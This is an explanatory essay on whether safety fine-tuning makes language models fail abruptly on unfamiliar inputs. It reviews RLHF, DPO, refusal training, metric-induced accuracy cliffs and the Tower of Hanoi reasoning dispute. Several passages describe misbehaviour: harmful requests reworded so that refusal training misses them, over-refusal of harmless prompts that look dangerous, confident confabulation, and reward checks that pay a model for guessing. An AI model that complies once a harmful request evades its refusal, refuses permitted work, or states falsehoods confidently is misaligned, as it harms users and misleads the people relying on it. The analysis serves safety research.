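# Does Safety Fine-Tuning Make Language Models Fail More Abruptly on Unfamiliar Inputs?

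## How language models are fine-tuned for safety

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. The first, pretraining, teaches the network to predict a very large body of text and produces a base model. The second, post-training, includes all later training and teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, write code and use tools. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests.

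If a model's answers get gradually worse as questions become less familiar, users get some warning. Safety fine-tuning might instead make the model switch suddenly to stating falsehoods confidently or helping with something harmful. Whether it does depends on what each training stage rewards, so a test has to establish which stages differ between the two models being compared.

### From predicting text to answering

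A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This procedure does not specifically train the model to answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gives the example that the resulting base model may respond to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. The post-trained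 model Tülu 3 405B gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Two prompts help show what each training stage changes. The first is harmful. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars" to illustrate safety training on Meta's chat model. The second is harmless but obscure, such as a question about the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century botanist. Pretraining treats them alike, since it rewards only the most likely continuation. A pretrained model might continue the first prompt with a scam email, a news story about scams or a list of further writing exercises. It would probably continue the second with a year, because biographical texts mostly give a year in that position, and a plausible wrong year fits the pattern nearly as well as the right one.

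Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with responses that people wrote or selected as good. Touvron and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer tokens, and they stopped collecting examples at 27,540, a very small dataset compared with the two trillion tokens used in pretraining. SFT trains the model to reproduce the demonstrated response, so the model learns to answer the scam request with an email or a refusal, depending on which one the data contain. In the botanist example, SFT trains the model to give the demonstrator's year, whether or not the model learned that fact in pretraining.

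### Reward models and the price of moving

People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They showed labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they broke up into pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model: a language model with a new final layer that gives a single number, the score, in place of next-token probabilities. For each pair, training minimises

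−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the labeller preferred, y₂ the other answer, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival. The difference between two scores is then an estimate of the log odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other.

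So the reward reflects human preference, including its gaps. The labellers in that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labellers who cannot check the botanist's birth year can judge only how the answer reads. Touvron and colleagues were also concerned that a reward model could favour fabricated answers if it lacked information that the chat model had, so they started their reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model. For the scam email, the reward depends on the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they gathered training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation, so InstructGPT is a rather weak example of safety training, although it is a landmark of RLHF.

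In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer from π, the model being trained, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over prompts and the answers π generates, where the ratio is how many times more likely an answer has become. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

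Touvron and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.01 for their two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Suppose training raises the probability of each token in a hundred-token answer by about 10.5%. The whole answer then becomes about 22,000 times more likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.1 units of reward. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.05, which would make the penalty for the same shift about 0.5. The two penalties are not strictly comparable, because the scale of the reward differs between projects.

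The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Without it, training can produce answers that score highly but that people dislike. Because the objective is averaged over the training prompts, it does not directly limit how far the model's behaviour moves on other kinds of prompts, including unfamiliar ones. The objective also has an exact solution, which is relevant to how varied the model's answers remain.

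Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Each example is a triplet of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. Training adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer, again with the reference model as the baseline. Lambert presents DPO as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem as RLHF.

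*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. A model cannot raise its score on such a check through flattery, but Verma warns that the check may still test the wrong thing. For example, a program that compares the model's answer for the botanist's year with the correct year gives zero to both a wrong year and an admission of ignorance, so the model can only gain by guessing.

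Current recipes mix these methods, and the names for them have changed meaning. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against an existing public reward model, with no new human labels. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), that final stage uses no KL penalty, so findings about the penalised objective may not apply to every recent model.

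### What refusal training adds

Refusal training uses the same methods with different data. In the simplest version, developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the ordinary SFT examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. It is harder to stop the model from refusing harmless requests too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) turns each harmful prompt into a pair of training prompts, with a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a benign request on a neighbouring topic that it should answer.

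Developers can also teach refusal through a reward, and *Llama 2* describes one such system in detail. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe responses to them. After training on a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team moved to RLHF with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward was the safety score if annotators had tagged the prompt as a safety risk or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. When asked to write a scam email, an early version of the model from before safety RLHF wrote it in full, while the final version refused and offered to help with something legitimate.

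That rule puts a threshold inside the training signal, which may lead the trained model to change its behaviour abruptly too, but this isn't certain because a network can fit a stepped reward with a smooth response. In a more direct illustration from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave o3, a model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions. The researchers picked this single pair of prompts to make a point, but it shows what can happen when a model is trained to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse.

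Their alternative scores the answer. The reward is h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation reduces the reward. A refusal that offers a safe alternative can score higher than a bare apology. The term "safety fine-tuning" therefore covers procedures that reward quite different behavior near the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests.

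The question about the botanist is harmless, so this training doesn't cover it. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention, and developers have to teach it with different examples or rewards. A model can therefore be thoroughly trained to refuse harmful requests without being trained to admit ignorance.

### What a base-versus-chat comparison mixes together

Safety training accounts for a modest share of the difference between a base model and the chat model made from it. Many researchers compare the two because companies release them together, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. *Llama 2* reports roughly 0.1 million safety examples and 0.9 million for helpfulness. The supervised fine-tuning mix for Olmo 3 has about 2.1 million examples. In the breakdown that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, the safety dataset CoCoNot contributes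 10,957 of them, while one tool-use dataset contributes 227,579 and one on Python algorithms contributes 186,345. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers tend to alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. A released chat model therefore reflects many rounds of choices that outsiders cannot see.

Prompt format explains part of the gap between base and fine-tuned models. In the InstructGPT study, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which were enough to signal that an answer was wanted but did not change the model's weights.

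Changes in measured safety are also hard to attribute to a particular training stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. An automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.0% after SFT for the Instruct version. The rate rose after DPO, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. Refusal training may not account for the whole drop, because a model that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable instruction-following tasks reached 10.3% without a dedicated refusal stage. The judge also counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives substantive help, so the base model's answers pass as safe when they drift into unrelated text. Latif and colleagues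 warn that the released checkpoints differ in data and objectives, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. Olmo 3's two main branches also overlap, since SFT for the Instruct version starts from the SFT checkpoint of the Think version, which learned to reason at length before answering.

A clean comparison would train two models from the same base, with the same helpfulness and skill data, chat format, and order and length of training. Only the safety examples or the safety reward would differ, and the experimenter would replace anything removed with ordinary examples. At test time, both models would get the same prompts, system message and sampling settings. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

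Few published experiments come close to isolating the effect of safety fine-tuning, and those that do answer somewhat different questions. Kirk and colleagues measured the same models after SFT and again after RLHF. This isolates the effect of RLHF but not of safety training, because the tasks were summarisation and following general instructions. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new reward and 87% from the one given refusal training. For OpenAI's production models, the figures were 90% for GPT-5 Thinking and 85% for o3, but those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Only the controlled pair supports a claim about the reward, and because both models in it had safety training, it cannot show how a model behaves without any.

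An ablation in *Llama 2* comes closest to comparing models with and without safety fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues trained six variants on the same helpfulness data plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the safety data, so the total amount of training also grew slightly. As the share of safety data increased, the mean safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the mean helpfulness score stayed level. Meta's own reward models produced these scores, using held-out prompts from the same annotation effort that supplied the training data. The team also tested the models on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Models trained on more safety data wrongly refused more of these prompts. False refusals were far less common on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data.

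## What it means to fail abruptly outside the training distribution

An off-distribution input is one unlike a model's training data. Each training stage uses different data, so we have to specify which stage we mean. For example, few texts mention the birth year of a minor botanist, so a question about it falls outside the pretraining data or at their edge. But the fine-tuning data probably contain thousands of questions with the same form. The reverse is true of a question about the capital of France, asked in a language missing from the fine-tuning data. The base model has learned the fact, but it hasn't been fine-tuned on examples of how an assistant answers in that language.

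Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to give plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond the pretraining data, and nonsense when a prompt goes beyond the fine-tuning data. They offer this rule of thumb as background to their experiments, and it leaves out an important failure for safety. A harmful request in an unusual format can be unlike the safety examples but still resemble the far more numerous helpfulness examples. The model may then give a competent answer to a request it should have refused.

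Missing knowledge is fairly easy to measure. Kang and colleagues showed the pretrained model a few worked examples and a trivia question, sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They took their test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so the form stayed familiar as the facts grew more obscure. Distance from the fine-tuning data is harder to measure because a new language, a new format and a new task differ from that data in separate ways, with no common scale.

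### Four senses of "abrupt"

Suppose a set of inputs is ordered from most to least familiar, relative to one training stage. A model degrades gracefully across these inputs if its decline is gradual, visible and limited in harm. It fails abruptly if moving to a slightly less familiar input brings a large change in accuracy, the type of response, the warning a reader gets, or harm.

Researchers usually measure failure by accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) define "reasoning collapse" as a sharp drop in the success rate, and they place it where the curve of accuracy against difficulty is steepest. Every falling curve has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't show that the drop is sharp. Showing that most of the total decline happens over a narrow range of difficulty would be stronger evidence.

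A model can switch from admitting ignorance to inventing a year, or from refusing a request to giving instructions. The signs that warn readers of an error, such as hedged wording, low stated confidence or visibly broken text, can also disappear, leaving an error that looks just like a correct answer. The harm depends on how the reader uses the answer as well as on the model, since a wrong dose of medicine may kill someone while a wrong birth year in a quiz does almost no harm.

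Accuracy curves can hide the other changes. Imagine two models that each answer 90% of familiar questions correctly and 30% of unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar questions, their responses divide as follows:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30% | 30% |
| No answer | 60% | 10% |
| False answer | 10% | 60% |
| False answers as a share of all failures | 14% | 86% |

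"No answer" covers admissions of ignorance, refusals and off-topic text. The two models could have identical accuracy curves even though Model B gives six times as many false answers.

Failures in the other senses can also occur independently. A model multiplying ever longer numbers may go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong while still producing well-formed numbers. A model that already gets every question wrong can switch from gibberish to confidently made-up answers while its accuracy stays at zero. If a model starts to comply with requests for scam emails, harm rises even though the emails may be very well written.

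*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this kind between real models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, the model stopped and wrote that the solution would exceed its limits. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 11%, and the remaining failures were wrong solutions. A user could see most of the older model's failures at once, but would usually have had to check the moves to find the newer model's. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to a particular kind of training. In a separate experiment, however, fine-tuning a model on successful solutions that contained no such statements cut the rate of these statements by more than half, which shows that fine-tuning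 can change how a model fails.

Researchers do not agree on which failures are graceful. Utsho and colleagues call it graceful when stronger models return well-formed but wrong solutions, and catastrophic collapse when weaker models return nothing complete or readable. That ranking may suit an engineer who has a program to check every move, but for a reader who cannot check, unreadable output is safer than a well-formed wrong solution.

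### How a metric can create a cliff

A steep fall in measured accuracy may come from the scoring rule. If a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only when every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of success is p²⁰, where p is the accuracy per step. That chance is 82% when p is 0.99, 36% when p is 0.95 and 12% when p is 0.90. The average number of correct steps is 19.8, 19 and 18 respectively, so a score that counted correct steps would fall gradually.

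The choice of horizontal axis can have a similar effect. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 60% with nine and 13% with eleven, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and to arrive suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues supposed that the loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token) falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of getting K tokens in a row right is then about

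[ exp( −(N/c)^α ) ]^K

if errors are independent. For long answers, this curve stays close to zero and then climbs quickly. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls smoothly.

They tested the idea on arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. When they kept the answers fixed but counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, the sudden gains became gradual. A larger test set also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero were above chance. In published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full marks if the correct option in a multiple-choice question has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. With two options, a drop in that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the grade from one to zero. *From Approximation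 to Emergence* (2026) states the general point as a formula. A pass-or-fail test measures the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a pass mark τ, and that probability can change sharply even when Z shifts smoothly.

This arithmetic does not depend on model size, so it also applies as inputs grow less familiar. But it does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining and found that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to rise sharply at the same pretraining loss whether it was scored by accuracy or by a continuous measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters on long additions, even under a continuous error score. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026)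 concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

An abrupt drop in score can matter to users even when it comes from the metric. If one wrong step ruins a proof or a program, the loss is as steep as the all-or-nothing score suggests. The smooth curve of per-step reliability shows that the model need not have changed how it works, and that a modest gain in that reliability could move the drop much further out.

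### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping (two groups of pieces swap places along a line), River Crossing (pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may share a bank) and Blocks World (the player rearranges stacks of blocks). Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they were mostly well below their length limits. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. The paper suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. *A Knockout Blow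 for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that even reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the cliffs came mainly from the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Long lists of moves also leave little room for error, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per token has less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution instead, several models handled 15 disks with high accuracy, though there were too few trials to give firm figures. Lawsen also claimed that models had hit their output limits, but this is less well supported. In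 the revised reply, Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, although their limits would have allowed 12 or 13, and attributes this to models stopping early.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) replicated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found mixed results. The model still broke down at around eight disks in Hanoi, even when the researchers kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time. In River Crossing, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. Once the researchers removed the unsolvable cases, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

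Other researchers then examined whether errors in executing steps could explain the Hanoi result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a word at every turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written working, was almost perfect at first, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%. The simple p²⁰ calculation assumes that accuracy per turn stays constant, but models made more errors as the conversation grew. They made still more if the conversation already contained mistakes, except for reasoning models, which were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way.

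Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a formula for errors that build up together. They assume that small inaccuracies accumulate inside the model until they cross a threshold and tip it towards a wrong token. The formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible directions in which to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (r c²) )

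where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give about 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. Accumulating errors thus produce a flatter plateau and a steeper drop, with no sudden loss of reasoning ability.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on a version of Tower of Hanoi that shuffled the disk labels, to rule out memorised solutions, and gave the algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed much as it had for the Apple team, and the formula fitted the collapse. It also fitted most of their other tasks, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When they made the model follow a single procedure, the formula fitted again. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be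 a real switch in behaviour.

There is also direct evidence that models can fail abruptly on single steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy and asked for one move per call. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% per move. On larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated attempts did not fix these moves, because the model kept choosing the same wrong one. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the puzzle itself is unlikely to be the whole cause. In these puzzles, a small change in the board brings a large change in correctness, which all-or-nothing scoring of the whole puzzle cannot explain.

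With better methods and newer models, the sharp drops come at longer or harder tasks. Sinha and colleagues show that if errors are independent and a model gets each step right with probability p, it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. On their running-total task, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves by splitting it into small steps. In tests published in April 2026, Utsho and colleagues still found sharp drops on nine kinds of puzzle, but at later points for the stronger models. GPT-5 Pro passed every level of a logic task on which most of the other models began to fail at level three. Only fully valid solutions counted, so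 it is unclear from the scores how much of each drop came from accumulated slips.

The dispute bears only indirectly on safety fine-tuning. Shojaee and colleagues compared matched pairs, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning delayed the collapse without preventing it. Every model in that comparison had been through post-training, so it tests the effect of reasoning, not of safety fine-tuning. The team also varied the puzzles' length and difficulty, which are not the same as unfamiliarity. They suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but could not check without the training data.

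### The argument that fine-tuning makes failure abrupt

The argument for "yes" has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning replaces visibly broken output with finished answers.
2. It makes a model's confidence less useful as a warning of error.
3. It concentrates probability on a few responses, so a small change in the input can switch the whole response.
4. It teaches refusal as a narrow response to certain triggers, and the refusal is absent when an input misses them.

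If all four hold, a fine-tuned model will give correct or safe answers up to some point and, just beyond it, will give wrong or harmful ones in the same confident style. Its base model would have rambled or repeated itself, and a reader would have noticed.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, provide evidence that complete answers replace broken output after instruction tuning. They asked models for more facts than exist, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Once the true answers run out, a model can stop, repeat itself or confabulate, meaning that it gives a false answer that is fluent and plausible. On average, instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less and confabulated more than their base versions. The comparison does not separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of instruction tuning.

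Low confidence may become a less reliable warning of error if labellers prefer answers that sound sure. To illustrate the premise about concentrated probability, suppose a base model gives answer A a 55% chance and answer B 45%, and a slight rewording of the question reverses the two figures. If training raises the odds between the answers to the tenth power, the same rewording lowers answer A's probability from 88% to 12%. o3's opposite responses to two wordings of the same pyrotechnics question are an example of narrow refusals, though a single hand-picked one.

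Only the claims about concentrated probability and narrow refusals are about how suddenly a model fails. If they are false, finished answers and unreliable confidence would still make a decline harder to see, but the decline could be just as gradual as it was before safety fine-tuning.

### The case against

Base models may not degrade gracefully. They sometimes repeat themselves, which alerts a reader, but they also confabulate in fluent prose. Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia base models about people who do not exist. Confabulations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, and no model abstained. On questions with real answers, longer pretraining also shifted errors from repetition to invention. Some of the shift from visible breakdown to plausible falsehood therefore happens before any fine-tuning, and a large base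 model may have little visible breakdown left for fine-tuning to remove.

The change also looks gradual where researchers have measured it. Ivgi and colleagues describe the shift between types of failure as continuous. Kang and colleagues found that, as questions grew less familiar, fine-tuned models drifted towards a default response learned from the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers paired unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the test questions became more obscure. Fine-tuning had added a warning that became more frequent as the risk of error rose. The chat version of Llama 3 70B shows something similar in a released model. It stopped early or changed the subject more often than its base version, so it gave fewer false facts overall, although a slightly larger share of the facts it gave were false.

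Concentrated probability can also make a model steadier. In the earlier example, suppose a rewording lowers the base model's probability for answer A from 80% to 70%. If training raises the odds to the tenth power, the trained model's probability for A is above 99.9% with either wording. The trained model is more erratic only when the answers are nearly tied, so users might see fewer switches overall. That depends on how many real questions are near ties, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

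Finally, a base model has no trained refusals to lose. In tests by Latif and colleagues, the base version of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers ten times as often as the finished Instruct model. If an odd phrasing returned the finished model to its base model's behaviour, the rate of unsafe answers would jump because post-training had lowered it so much, but the user would be no worse off than with the base model. This reply is stronger on how often unsafe answers occur than on how harmful they are. A chat model has learned to answer fully and to the point, so when it misses a harmful request, it may give more usable help than a base model that drifts into other text.

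## Whether performance falls faster as inputs become less familiar

A steep fall in the quality of a model's answers is the easiest kind of abrupt failure to measure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes that fall steeper. They started with LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

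The experiment covered summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, the models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. The familiar test used unseen Reddit posts, and the unfamiliar test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, the familiar test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. The two unfamiliar tests were AlpacaEval, which pools instructions from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, whose prompts each contain several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. These inputs are unfamiliar relative to the fine-tuning data, but the base model had probably seen many news articles in pretraining.

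GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, written by a person for the summaries and by an older OpenAI model for the instructions. A model's score was the percentage of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to the reference.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's score on familiar inputs minus its score on unfamiliar ones. A model that beats the reference on 60% of familiar prompts and 40% of unfamiliar ones has a gap of 20 points. A small gap suggests a gentle decline, but it can also mean that the model scored low on familiar inputs. A model that falls from 30% to 20% has half the gap of the first, although both lose a third of their score and the second does worse on both kinds of input. Part of a gap can also come from the references, since news summaries may be harder to beat than Reddit ones. That part affects every model in the same way, so the gap is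 more useful for comparing models than for measuring any one of them.

RLHF, SFT and best-of-16 all lost about the same amount of performance between summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news, and between the familiar instructions and AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clearly smaller drop than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest set. In absolute terms, best-of-16 beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT at summarizing both Reddit posts and news. On all three instruction sets, RLHF came first and SFT came last.

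A direct comparison between the models was slightly more favourable to RLHF. When GPT-4 chose between an RLHF answer and an SFT answer, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. The paper's abstract says that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially as the shift grows, but its discussion says that on milder shifts RLHF generalises about as well as SFT or slightly worse.

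The reward model agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons, a small drop given that people also agree with one another less about news summaries. Best-of-16 had the same gap between Reddit and news as the SFT model it sampled from. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model still worked on news and that performance fell because the SFT model's answers got worse.

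In a further experiment, they used OPT models, an older family from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on only part of the Reddit data (the shorter posts, the more negative ones, or those from a relationships forum) and tested it on the rest. They report that best-of-N sampling generalised best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, and that RLHF's gap shrank more clearly with model size. But the reward model that scored the outputs had learned from the same kind of preference data as the reward models used in training, which may favour methods that select or train for a high reward.

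### What the experiment leaves open

These results count against the idea that reward training makes quality fall faster, but the evidence is thin in several places. The results compare RLHF with SFT, so we can't tell from them whether a fine-tuned model declines faster than its base model. The published gaps would look the same if SFT made the decline steeper and RLHF then left it unchanged or partly reversed it.

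The choice of judge matters too. As a check, two people labelled summaries for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On that sample, GPT-4 and the human raters give opposite answers about which method has the larger gap:

| Judge and model | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| GPT-4, RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Human raters, SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
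| Human raters, RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 points |

With 25 inputs, each summary accounts for four percentage points, so the human figures are not enough to conclude that the RLHF model's performance declines faster, but they show that a difference between two gaps can depend on who judges the summaries.

Two or three test sets are also too few to show how performance declines. If a score falls from 50% to 30% between one set and the next, it may have fallen steadily or dropped all at once. The sets also may not lie on a single scale of unfamiliarity. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured how closely the test prompts resembled the SFT prompts by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. AlpacaEval was less similar to the training prompts, while Sequential Instructions differed mainly in difficulty. RLHF's clearest advantage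 therefore came on instructions that were harder but not especially unusual.

The same study addresses safety training more directly than Kirk's. Janiak and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA 7B that had been through SFT without safety data. They then trained it by several methods, including RLHF and DPO, on a mixture of ordinary and safety preference data. Llama 3.1 70B judged factual accuracy, and the score was the share of answers at least as good as the reference. With nearly deterministic sampling, the gap on AlpacaEval was 14.1 points for SFT, 14.6 for DPO and 17.3 for RLHF. On Sequential Instructions, all three gaps were within two points of zero.

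Adding preference and safety training made little difference to how fast factual accuracy fell, and RLHF's advantage on Sequential Instructions did not reappear. Janiak and colleagues suggest that overall win rates, which the earlier study used, may also reflect style or brevity. I would not read much into RLHF's slightly larger AlpacaEval gap, because the gaps differ by only a few points and the judge agreed with human annotators on factuality 77.6% of the time.

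The study also cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of data, because the models trained on safety examples were trained on ordinary preference examples at the same time.

### A cliff caused by unvarying prompts

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can make performance drop abruptly comes from SFT on narrow tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

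On the text version of the navigation task, the starting checkpoint chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while further SFT lowered it to 1.3%. On the card game, the starting success rate of 11.5% rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with SFT. The versions with images followed the same pattern. These comparisons are with the starting checkpoint, so the additional SFT caused the collapse, and a change of vocabulary was enough to trigger it.

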